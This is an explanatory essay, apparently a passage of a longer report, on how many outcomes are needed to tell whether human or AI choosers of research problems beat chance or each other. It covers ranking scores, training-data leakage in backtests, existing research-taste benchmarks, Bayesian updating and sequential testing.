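In *Power Calculations*, a guide from the research centre J-PAL, Leier and Turley Smith describe a simpler lottery. Their hypothetical agency receives 700 proposals a year, funds the best ten outright, excludes about 200 weak ones and holds a lottery among the other 490. To detect whether a grant leads to 1.25 extra papers over five years, the agency would need 2,160 proposals if the analysis can adjust well for applicants' past publications and other characteristics, 4,016 with weaker adjustment and about 5,700 with none. Five years of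 the lottery would provide 2,450, which is enough only if the analysis can adjust well.

This design measures how a grant affects a researcher, but a funder can also use the lottery to test choosers by asking them to score all the proposals before the draw. High-scoring and low-scoring proposals then have the same chance of funding, so the funder can compare how the funded ones in each group turn out. One lottery can test any number of choosers, including AI systems, without giving any of them control over the money. However, the test covers only the middle group, not the proposals that looked outstanding or hopeless.

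Five years of Leier and Turley Smith's lottery would fund about 1,000 proposals, just enough to detect a link between scores and citations as weak as the one among the National Institutes of Health's funded grants. If 1% of proposals led to breakthroughs, there would be about ten among the 1,000, and at least nine of the ten would have to come from the half a chooser scored higher for the chooser to pass a two-sided 5% test.

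## Testing people and AI systems on the same list of candidates

If several choosers rank the same list of candidate problems, every breakthrough on the list is evidence about all of them, even if none of them would have picked it. A record of choices contains much less evidence, because when a chooser picks 20 problems out of 1,000, a breakthrough among the other 980 counts only as a miss. A ranking also distinguishes a chooser who nearly picked that breakthrough, putting it 30th, from one who was badly wrong and put it 900th.

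### How many breakthroughs a ranking needs

The usual score for a ranking, called the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly drawn breakthrough ranks above a randomly drawn ordinary candidate. It is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose a list of 100 candidates contains two breakthroughs, and a chooser ranks them 10th and 40th. The first ranks above 89 of the 98 ordinary candidates and the second above 60, so the score is 149 out of 196, or 0.76.

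If a chooser ranks at random, each breakthrough is equally likely to land anywhere on the list. Its position, measured from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, then has an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. When ordinary candidates far outnumber breakthroughs, the average position of the breakthroughs is the chooser's score, so the usual formula gives

breakthroughs needed = 7.85 × (1/12) / (score − 0.5)²

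| Score | Breakthroughs needed to tell it from chance | Breakthrough rate in the chooser's top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 262 | 1.6 times the base rate |
| 0.6 | 65 | 2.5 times |
| 0.7 | 16 | 5.7 times |

The last column assumes that the chooser's ratings of breakthroughs and of ordinary candidates follow two bell curves of equal width.

On the same assumption, a chooser whose top 1% contains breakthroughs at twice the base rate has a score of 0.576. Detecting that takes about 112 breakthroughs, which requires a list of about 11,000 candidates at a base rate of 1%. If the tester looked only at which candidates made the top 1%, the test would need the same 1,000 or so choices as a test against a known base rate, so the list would need about 100,000 candidates.

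The gain disappears if the chooser is skilled only at picking the top of the list. Someone who doubles the breakthrough rate in their top 1% but orders everything else at random scores only 0.505, and distinguishing that score from chance takes about 26,000 breakthroughs. For such a chooser, counting the breakthroughs among the top picks is a better test.

A test also needs more breakthroughs when their outcomes are linked. If breakthroughs come in groups of five that depend on the same new method, and positions within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the test needs three times as many, or about 196 for a score of 0.6.

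Nobody can carefully rank 11,000 problems, but a tester can keep all the breakthroughs and draw a random sample of the ordinary candidates. With four ordinary candidates for each breakthrough, the test needs only a quarter more breakthroughs than it would with the full list. Detecting a score of 0.6 then takes 82 breakthroughs and about 330 ordinary candidates. At nine minutes per candidate, one person could rate them all in about 60 hours.

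### Comparing two good choosers

Telling two good choosers apart takes far more evidence than telling either from chance, because the gap between them is smaller and both scores are uncertain. With the same bell curves, distinguishing a score of 0.70 from 0.75 takes about 390 breakthroughs if the two choosers' errors are unrelated. If they tend to overrate and underrate the same breakthroughs, with a correlation of 0.5, it takes about 200, because the shared errors cancel. This reduction is possible only when both rank the same list.

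Many tests of AI systems use pairs of candidates instead of a full ranking, and count how often the system picks the better one. Distinguishing 70% accuracy from 75% takes about 1,250 pairs per system if each system judges different pairs. If both systems judge the same pairs and disagree on 20% of them, about 620 pairs are enough.

Choosers can also state a probability for each candidate, which shows how confident they are as well as what they prefer. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For a candidate with true probability p and stated probability q, the statistician Aldous splits its expected value into two parts:

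p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the same for every chooser, and only the second reflects skill. If a problem has a 2% chance of a breakthrough and a chooser states 1%, the first part is 0.0196 and the second is 0.0001, so the chooser's error is tiny compared with the part due to luck. The *log score*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is more sensitive to rare successes. When a breakthrough occurs, the Brier penalty is 0.98 for a chooser who gave it a 1% chance and 0.998 for one who gave it 0.1%. Their log penalties are 4.6 and 6.9.

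If the tester grades outcomes as failure, modest result or breakthrough, the Brier score can also favor a forecaster who gave the actual result a lower probability. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives an example with three possible results in which a forecaster who gave the actual result a 50% chance scores better than one who gave it 55%, because the score also depends on how they divided the remaining probability between the other two results.

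Comparing choosers by the probabilities they give still takes many cases. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, written for the forecasting site Metaculus, simulates a perfect forecaster and several noisier ones. Even with 100 independent questions and a fairly large gap in skill, the difference in log scores was statistically significant less than half the time. The true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. A question about an event with a 1% chance supplies much less evidence than a typical question in that simulation.

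### Research with known outcomes

A tester could ask choosers to rank the open problems of 2010 and score the rankings the same day, because the results are already known. But this works only if the choosers don't know which problems led to breakthroughs. A system with no skill at choosing that recognises one in five of the breakthroughs, puts those at the top and orders everything else at random would score 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking.

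An AI system usually learns outcomes from its training data, a problem known as *leakage*. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast as a blend:

stated probability = (1 − w) × honest probability + w × outcome

where w is the share of the answer that the system has absorbed. With the Brier score, a system that has absorbed half the answer gets 75% of the benefit of knowing it completely. In a ranking, much less is enough. If a system would honestly have given a future breakthrough a 1% chance, w = 0.05 raises that to 6%, while an ordinary candidate with the same honest chance falls slightly. Zhang and Stadie conclude that leakage is worst for outcomes that surprised people and that the training data covered well. Breakthroughs tend to be both.

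Telling a system to ignore what it learned after 2010 does not reliably stop it from using that knowledge. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), language models can't reliably date their own knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions work worst when the later knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

Developers publish a "knowledge cutoff" for most models, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model may know about later events. One version of GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, gave the right date for a meeting in mid-November 2023 once the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, though it could have guessed the date from earlier reports. The paper recommends using the model's release date as a safe limit, provided that nobody updates the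 model or its instructions afterwards.

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie applied a version of this check to five leading models, using only questions whose answers appeared after each model's cutoff. Four still seemed to have leakage. Even without leakage, a model's training data is more informative about the period near its cutoff, so its forecasts get worse with distance from it. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions there are. A tester needs outside information, such as the results of a second model with an earlier cutoff, or a sudden jump in error exactly at a known cutoff.

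Another remedy is to train a system only on old text. Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, trained a separate model of scientific language for every year from 2013 to 2025. They also rebuilt the tokenizer (the component that splits words into pieces) for each year, because a tokenizer built on later text gives compact codes to terms that only became common later. These models turn papers into numbers that can be compared, but ranking the papers would require a further program. Other models trained on old text can hold conversations. *Time Machine Experiments* describes Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from text published before 1930. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one with 7 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. A good result from such a model would show that an AI system can choose well, but not that a current one does.

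The way a list is compiled can reveal outcomes. Paleka and colleagues found that simple classifiers answered over 80% of one set of yes-or-no questions correctly, because other researchers had written the questions from later news reports, which cover what happened more than what didn't. A list of research problems drawn from published papers has the same fault, since abandoned projects produce few papers. The tester should instead take every entry from a record made at the time, such as all applications to a grant programme in one year.

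Summaries can also give away the outcomes, because someone rewriting an old proposal today may describe the eventual winner more fully or more confidently. Using the original texts avoids this. If rewriting is unavoidable, the tester can check whether length and style alone predict the outcomes. Search tools can reveal later knowledge even when results are limited by date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology was prominent, although it became widely known only with the pandemic.

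Human experts also know how famous problems turned out, and unlike AI systems, they can't be retrained on only older text. Past research is therefore better for testing AI systems against chance than for comparing them with people.

### What existing tests of research taste measure

Existing tests differ mainly in what they count as the right answer. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citations. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) uses the preferences of AI safety researchers, and *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses the prestige of the journal that published an article. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses experimental results. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares proposals written by AI systems with the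 papers that scientists later published. TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn) scores the solution that a series of experiments leads to.

| Test | What the system does | Size | Human result | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Picks the more cited of two papers | 1,000 pairs | None | 83% |
| Baig and colleagues | Picks the preferred of two proposals | 92 pairs | 77% | 60% |
| Gong and colleagues | Assigns a management idea to one of four journal tiers | 120 ideas | 42% | 59% |
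| Wen and colleagues | Picks the method that works better for a set goal | 1,585 pairs, 45 of them also judged by people | 49% of the 45 | 64% of the 45, 77% of all |
| Zhong and colleagues | Writes proposals from the literature up to 2025 | Over 90,000 proposals in four fields | 100% by definition | 18% on average for ideas |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Designs experiments on a set problem | 8 tasks, 24 experts | 1 | 2.3 times as efficient |

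Tong and colleagues trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs in which one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to pick the more cited paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Their best model scored 82.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training. With 1,000 pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

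Leakage doesn't explain the result, because the trained model still scored 81.4% on 194 pairs of papers that appeared after the release of the model it was trained from. But testing a recent model only on papers newer than it leaves little time for citations to build up. These papers had been out for seven to eleven months when Tong and colleagues counted their citations. The models also read finished abstracts, which usually report the findings, while someone choosing a problem has to decide before there are any. Other work has used "citation velocity", the speed at which a paper collects citations, according to *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), but that is also an early proxy.

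In *TASTE*, the models read proposals for research that had not yet been done, which is much closer to choosing a problem. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, they agreed with each other about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs, and kept only comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with 77% of the remaining preferences.

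With 92 pairs, the test has 80% power to detect a system that is right about 65% of the time, 15 points above chance. Fable 5, the best of 19 models, was right 60% of the time, which is borderline significant. But if all 19 had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored about 60% too. The pairs are also not fully independent, since one proposal can appear in ten of them. On the other hand, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which would be a coincidence if it were only guessing.

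The researchers' lead over Fable 5 is more convincing, at about 2.5 standard errors if the pairs are independent. But they lead at predicting what other researchers prefer, so a system that was better than all of them at recognising which proposals would succeed could still score below 77%.

Gong and colleagues removed the methods and results from published articles and kept only the research question and its theoretical framing. In management research, the majority view of journal editors and editorial board members matched the journal's tier for 42% of the ideas, compared with 25% by guessing. A small model trained on 4,479 earlier examples was right for 59%, while leading models without that training averaged 31%. The trained model had therefore learned which questions prestigious journals publish better than the editors had, although each majority came from only about three votes. The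 test didn't measure whether those questions later proved important. The original authors had also framed their questions after seeing their results, so some hindsight probably remains.

Wen and colleagues' test uses real outcomes, but the research problem is already chosen. Given two methods for, say, making a model ignore its safety training, the system predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 pairs, their fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%) and the majority view of five experts on 22 (48.9%). That gap is about 1.5 standard errors if their errors were unrelated, so it is weak evidence that the system is better than the experts. Its 77% accuracy on all 1,585 pairs is strong evidence that it beats chance. On unpublished ideas, which can't have leaked into its training data, it was right 63.6% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through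 Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar design with 11,488 pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards, and the research goal is again set in advance.

TasteVal has the best human comparison. At least two experts attempted each task with the same computing budget as the models, and the best attempt became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results with less than half as much computing, which made it more than twice as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37 times). The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks. However, neither the experts nor the models chose the problems. In a side experiment on four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models, and the models' efficiency fell by roughly half. The fall was not statistically significant, but if it is real, skill at experiments may carry over poorly to choosing problems, where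 feedback is slow and nobody supplies a score.

Zhong and colleagues let AI systems choose their own problems. The systems read the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals, which the researchers compared with papers from January to August 2026. The proposals' ideas overlapped with those in the human papers 18% as much as the human papers' ideas overlapped with each other. Leakage is unlikely to explain this overlap, because models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later models did. The systems often picked problems similar to the scientists' but rarely chose the same approaches.

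This measures how closely a system follows the crowd, so a chooser who spotted a breakthrough that everyone else had overlooked would lose marks for it. To address this objection, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals without knowing who had written them. The experts gave the lowest ratings to the AI proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that most of these were weak rather than ahead of their time. But these ratings are opinions, and nobody has carried out the proposals.

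Vague proposals can also match later papers easily. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of research ideas on 52 topics. The older Qwen2.5 models scored above GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5 scored below it. The Qwen2.5 forecasts were broader, though Li and colleagues could not tell how much that had raised their scores.

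### Whether success on typical pairs extends to breakthroughs

A system can judge most pairs of candidates correctly and still be no help in finding breakthroughs among the good ones. Suppose a list contains 5,000 weak candidates, 4,900 solid ones and 100 breakthroughs, and a system always recognises the weak ones but can only guess between a breakthrough and solid work. If we draw pairs at random from different classes, it is right 99% of the time. It also ranks breakthroughs above other candidates about 75% of the time, because about half of the others are weak. But a funder who has already rejected the weak candidates would do no better with this system than by choosing at random. To detect this problem, a tester should compare breakthroughs with candidates that experts at the time thought were good.

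There is some reason to hope that choosers who are good at picking ordinary successes are also good at picking breakthroughs. Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito's formula implies a similar link for institutions, but it describes who produces papers, not who can recognise good ones in advance. The NIH's grant reviewers were better at finding breakthroughs than at avoiding failures, which shows that skill at one doesn't guarantee equal skill at the other.

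The existing tests are also too small to settle this. Tong and colleagues' 1,000 pairs contain 2,000 papers. If fewer than 0.02% of papers are landmarks, a random 2,000 would contain less than one on average. Selecting pairs with a large citation gap raises that number, but even a tenfold increase would bring it to only about four.

*SciImpact* (2026) comes closest to testing the prediction of rare successes, because one of its tasks is to predict which of two papers won a best-paper award at a computer science conference. These awards are rare, but a committee gives them when the paper is new, so they reflect another early opinion of the paper.

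### What a claim of better-than-human choice would need

To show that an AI system chooses research problems better than people do, a tester would need a list of every problem people could have chosen on a given date, including those that later came to nothing, described in texts from that date. The system must have finished training before any outcomes were known, or it must rank the list now and the tester must wait for the outcomes, as with Gracia's sealed lists. The tester must also set the threshold for a breakthrough in advance and apply it to each problem's final value, or to a proxy that has already predicted breakthroughs for many different choosers.

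The human experts should work in the field, read the same texts as the AI system and have enough time. The tester has to decide beforehand how to combine their views. In Wen and colleagues' test, the experts' majority view was right on 48.9% of pairs, but picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the answers raised this to 60%. Either figure could serve as "human performance", so the system's lead could be reported as 15 points or 4.

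If the experts score 0.6 and the system 0.7, showing the difference takes about 115 breakthroughs, or 57 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. With four ordinary candidates per breakthrough, the 57 rises to about 70, alongside about 290 ordinary candidates. Real experts may score lower than 0.6. In Fang and colleagues' data, NIH reviewers favoured the better-cited of two grants only 54% of the time, though all these grants had scored well. Showing that a system scoring 0.6 beats experts scoring 0.54 would take about 350 breakthroughs, or 180 with correlated errors.

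The breakthroughs should come from several fields and periods, so that one lucky bet on a method can't decide the result. Paleka and colleagues describe the same danger in forecasting tests, where a system that bets all its answers on one uncertain event has a good chance of finishing first.

Even a perfect test of this kind covers only problems already on the list. Some of the best choosers may be good mainly because they think of problems that nobody else has considered. Testing that ability requires funding research on each chooser's own proposals and counting the breakthroughs. At a base rate of 1%, detecting a doubled rate would again take about 2,300 projects per chooser.

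## How much evidence is enough to act on

A funder who has to allocate money this year can't wait for 2,300 projects per chooser. A significance test measures how surprising a record would be if the chooser were ordinary, but the funder needs to know which chooser will probably do better, and by how much. If two choosers cost the same and one has to get the grant, the funder should back whichever looks better, however weak the evidence.

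Technology firms face a similar choice when they test product changes on their users. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) object that significance tests ignore the size of effects and the gains lost by missing good changes. For one group of experiments at Netflix, they calculated that if changes cost nothing to make, returns would be highest with a one-sided p-value threshold closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In a simulated example, requiring 0.05 lost up to nearly 80% of the returns, though their formula uses 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to a stricter one-sided threshold of 0.025. The usual 0.05 would be right for the Netflix experiments if each change took several engineers about a year, or if the company weighted losses about 60 times as heavily as gains.

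### Updating on a record

Suppose a chooser has three breakthroughs in 50 choices, and the funder wonders whether this chooser's true rate is 5% or the ordinary 1%. The *likelihood ratio* measures how many times more probable the record is at the higher rate:

(0.05/0.01)³ × (0.95/0.99)⁴⁷ = 125 × 0.144 ≈ 18

The three breakthroughs favour a 5% rate over a 1% rate by 125 to 1, and the 47 failures reduce that to 18 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the funder multiplies this ratio by the odds it assigned before seeing the record. If one chooser in 100 has a 5% rate and the rest have a 1% rate, those odds are 1 to 99, and the record raises them to 18 to 99, a probability of 15%. The chooser's expected rate is then 0.15 × 5% + 0.85 × 1%, or about 1.6%.

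This chooser is probably ordinary, yet the funder can expect about 55% more breakthroughs per project than from a chooser picked at random. (In the earlier example of 1,000 choosers, the probability was 25% because it covered everyone with three *or more* breakthroughs.)

The result depends heavily on the *prior*, which is what the funder believed before seeing the record.

| Share of choosers with a 5% rate | Expected rate before the record | Probability of a 5% rate after it | Expected rate after it |
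|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.00% | 1.8% | 1.07% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.04% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 1.4% | 67% | 3.7% |

The record is statistically significant in every row on a one-sided test (p = 0.014), but in the first row the chooser is still 98% likely to be ordinary. Two breakthroughs would not be significant (p = 0.09), but with the prior in the last row they would raise the expected rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, which is enough reason to give the chooser more money.

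The funder also has to consider how good the better choosers are. If one chooser in 100 is better but has a breakthrough rate of 2% instead of 5%, three breakthroughs favour the better chooser by only 5 to 1, and the expected rate rises to 1.05%. Shared luck also weakens the evidence. In the earlier example where each chooser puts all 50 bets on one paradigm, three breakthroughs favour a skilled chooser by 5 to 1 instead of 18 to 1.

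### Shrinking impressive records

Real choosers fall into more than two kinds. If their success rates vary continuously, the best estimate of any one chooser's rate lies between their own record and the average. Moving the estimate toward the average is called *shrinkage*, and the size of the adjustment depends on how ability is distributed.

The table compares two priors, each with an average breakthrough rate of 1%. The thin-tailed prior is equivalent to having already seen one breakthrough in 100 choices. The heavy-tailed prior is a Pareto distribution with a minimum rate of 0.5% and a tail exponent of 2.

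| Breakthroughs in 50 choices | Raw rate | Estimate, thin-tailed ability | Estimate, heavy-tailed ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 6% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 10% | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 20% | 7.3% | 16% |

If ability is heavy-tailed rather than thin-tailed, estimates of it should shrink more towards the average after a good record and less after an extraordinary one. Only 6% of choosers have breakthrough rates above 2%, compared with 14% under the thin-tailed prior, so two breakthroughs are more likely to be luck. But one chooser in 400 has a rate above 10%, compared with fewer than one in 30,000, so ten breakthroughs are more likely to reflect skill. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes the same pattern in product tests. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve,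 every estimate shrinks towards the average by the same proportion, but if quality is heavy-tailed, small effects shrink a lot and outliers hardly at all.

*Empirical Bayes* is a way to estimate a prior from the results of many past experiments. A funder could do the same with the records of many choosers. The prior's tail would be the hardest to estimate, because so few choosers are in it.

A funder can trust outliers this much only when luck is thin-tailed, as it is when the funder counts breakthroughs. If the funder averages payoffs, an extreme result may come from heavy-tailed luck, as with the most successful firms in Denrell and colleagues' simulation. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data* examined 699 trials in Amazon's supply chain, where single outcomes can be enormous. Methods that cut off or strongly downweighted the largest values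 gave biased but more accurate estimates.

### Many small tests or a few precise ones

If weak evidence is useful, a funder might do better to test many ideas briefly than a few thoroughly. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that a firm gains more from testing many ideas on fewer users each when the distribution of idea quality has a very heavy tail, and more from a few large tests when the tail is thinner.

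The dividing line is a tail exponent of 3, and *A/B Testing*, a 2018 version by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, gives a simple argument for it. A test on n users measures an idea's effect with a standard error of σ/√n. Suppose the firm adopts only ideas that measure at least five standard errors above zero. It will then catch nearly every idea whose true effect is above 7σ/√n. If true effects have a power-law tail with exponent α, the total value above that line is proportional to

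n^((α−1)/2)

Now divide N users equally among I ideas, so that n = N/I. Multiplying the value of one test by I gives a total proportional to

N^((α−1)/2) × I^((3−α)/2)

With α below 3, the total value grows as the firm tests more ideas. At α = 1.5, testing ten times as many ideas brings 5.6 times the value. At α = 4, it brings only a third of the original value, because the smaller tests miss too many of the moderate successes that make up most of the value.

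Azevedo and colleagues estimated α from 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing. The average experiment had about 20 million users and ran for 11 days. For the main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, α was 1.15. A test on one million users would have captured 75% of the value of one on 20 million, so twenty of these smaller tests would be worth 15 times as much as one large test, if Bing had enough equally good ideas. But for two measures of long-run engagement, α was about 4, which favours large tests. Bing's engineers consider these measures more important, but changes in them are very hard to detect.

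The estimated exponents for the monetary payoffs of research are well below 3, which seems to favour many small projects. But this holds only if a small test can reveal an enormous success, and an early research result may not. If a pilot study costs a tenth as much as a full project, ten pilots on different problems find more breakthroughs than one full project only if each pilot has more than a tenth of the full project's chance of revealing one. The model also leaves out the fixed costs of a test, such as equipping a laboratory, and Azevedo and colleagues caution against applying their Bing results to very different settings.

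Testing choosers also differs from testing ideas because the exponent that matters is that of skill, which may be thin-tailed even when payoffs are not. Sudijono and colleagues found that many small tests can be best even when quality follows a bell curve, so thin tails alone don't justify giving long trials to a few choosers. Small tests are useless mainly when the tester starts with a strong presumption against each idea, which weak evidence can't overturn. If a funder initially has no preference between a new chooser and the usual one, and can switch freely, even a short record is useful. By Sudijono and colleagues' formula, the record's value then grows with the square root of its length, so spreading choices over more choosers increases the total value.

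### Stopping when the evidence is clear

A tester can also reach a decision with fewer choices by checking the evidence after each result. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out the standard method. To compare a rate of 2% with one of 1%, the tester starts with a likelihood ratio of 1. Each breakthrough doubles it, and each failure reduces it by about 1%, so 68 failures cancel one breakthrough. The tester accepts the higher rate if the ratio reaches 16 and the lower rate if it falls to 0.21. These bounds are 0.80/0.05 and 0.20/0.95, which give roughly a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power.

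Five breakthroughs in the first 73 choices would be enough to accept the 2% rate, and none in the first 154 would be enough to accept the 1% rate. The test takes about 490 choices on average if the true rate is 2% and about 430 if it is 1%, compared with about 790 for a one-sided test of fixed length. The true averages are slightly higher because a breakthrough can carry the likelihood ratio well past the upper bound. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two rates is true. Clinical trials that check their results only at a few planned times typically need 60% to 70% of the patients that a fixed-length trial would need, according to *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation* (Jennison, 2024).

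Delay in learning outcomes reduces this saving. Suppose a chooser makes 50 choices a year, and each outcome becomes known after exactly ten years. The sequential test then ends after about 20 years on average, and the fixed test after 26. But by year 20 the chooser has already made about 990 choices, more than the 790 the fixed test requires, so the sequential test saves six years without reducing the number of choices made. At 5,000 choices a year, the chooser would make all 790 within two months, and stopping early would save almost no time either.

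### Moving money gradually

A funder can shift money towards whichever chooser is doing better before the evidence is conclusive. One common rule, *Thompson sampling*, gives each chooser a share equal to the probability that they are the best. Suppose A has three breakthroughs in 50 choices and B has one. Under the thin-tailed prior from the shrinkage table, the probability that A is better is 81%, so A gets 81% of the next round's money and B gets 19%. A two-sided significance test would give a p-value of 0.63. If choosers differ less, so that the prior is worth 1,000 earlier choices instead of 100, A gets only 66%.

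B keeps a share of the money because the funder might be wrong about A, and would never find out if B had no more projects. If results take ten years, the funder has no new evidence for changing the shares until then. Using a proxy for results would let the funder change them sooner, but it might move money towards fashionable problems.

Lenient thresholds can also change what people propose. In *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), engineers receive a bonus when a change passes a noisy test and the firm adopts it. At a one-sided threshold of 2.5%, an engineer gains from testing a worthless change only if the bonus is more than 40 times the engineer's own cost. At a threshold of 50%, a bonus of just over twice the cost is enough. Liu, Liu and colleagues find that a share in a change's long-run value can be a better reward, or a useful addition to the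 bonus, but it can still encourage bad proposals if engineers don't bear their part of large losses. Someone choosing research problems would have to wait years for such a reward.

### Decisions that are hard to undo

Acting on weak evidence makes sense when mistakes are easy to correct. A small grant, for example, ends after a few years. Putting someone in charge of a research programme may break up teams and end lines of work that are hard to restart, so the funder needs stronger evidence.

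Explicit costs show how much stronger. Take the chooser with three breakthroughs in 50 choices, and suppose again that one chooser in 100 has a 5% rate and the rest have 1%. The funder could move 20 projects to this chooser, with paperwork that costs as much as two ordinary projects, or 0.02 breakthroughs. Or the funder could hand over a programme of 1,000 projects. Suppose the disruption would cost as much as 400 projects, or four breakthroughs, and undoing the change would cost another four if the chooser proved to be ordinary. (All these costs are invented.)

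| | Move 20 projects | Hand over 1,000 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Extra breakthroughs if the chooser's rate is 5% | 0.8 | 40 |
| Cost of the change, in breakthroughs | 0.02 | 4 |
| Further cost if the chooser is ordinary | 0 | 4 |
| Probability of a 5% rate needed to break even | 2.5% | 18% |
| Likelihood ratio needed to break even | 2.5 to 1 | 22 to 1 |
| Expected gain after three breakthroughs in 50 | 0.10 | −1.2 |

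The record's ratio of 18 to 1 easily justifies the small grant but not the handover. Two breakthroughs would have been enough to justify the grant. Four would have raised the ratio to 94 to 1, and the handover would then also have had a positive expected value.

The evidence needed to switch rises with the costs of changing and reversing course relative to the possible gain, not with the size of the programme alone. If handing over 1,000 projects cost only 50 times as much as moving 20 and were as easy to undo, both decisions would require the same probability that the chooser is better. If the cost of switching is fixed, a larger programme requires less evidence. *A Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Model of Sequential Experimentation with Delayed Response* (Chick, Forster and Pertile, 2017) models the choice between two medical treatments with a fixed switching cost. Switching is worthwhile if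 the expected benefit per patient, multiplied by the number of future patients, exceeds that one-time cost.

The evidence needed to justify a change rises with the cost of making it, and how fast it rises depends on the prior. In the product tests that Azevedo and colleagues analysed, a change that costs nothing is worth making if its measured effect is at least 0.47 standard errors above zero. If the change costs as much as a 0.01% improvement is worth, the threshold is 2.39 standard errors. If it costs five times as much, the threshold rises by only about half, to 3.61, because an effect that large is probably real when quality is heavy-tailed.

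Even when handing over the programme would produce more breakthroughs on average, the funder may gain more by testing the chooser again first. Suppose the funder gives the same chooser another 50 projects and hands over the programme only if at least two become breakthroughs. A chooser with a 5% rate passes this test 72% of the time, while an ordinary chooser passes 9% of the time. About 59% of the choosers who pass have the 5% rate. The expected gain from the handover rises from −1.2 breakthroughs to 3.4, and would still be 1.7 if the years of waiting halved it.
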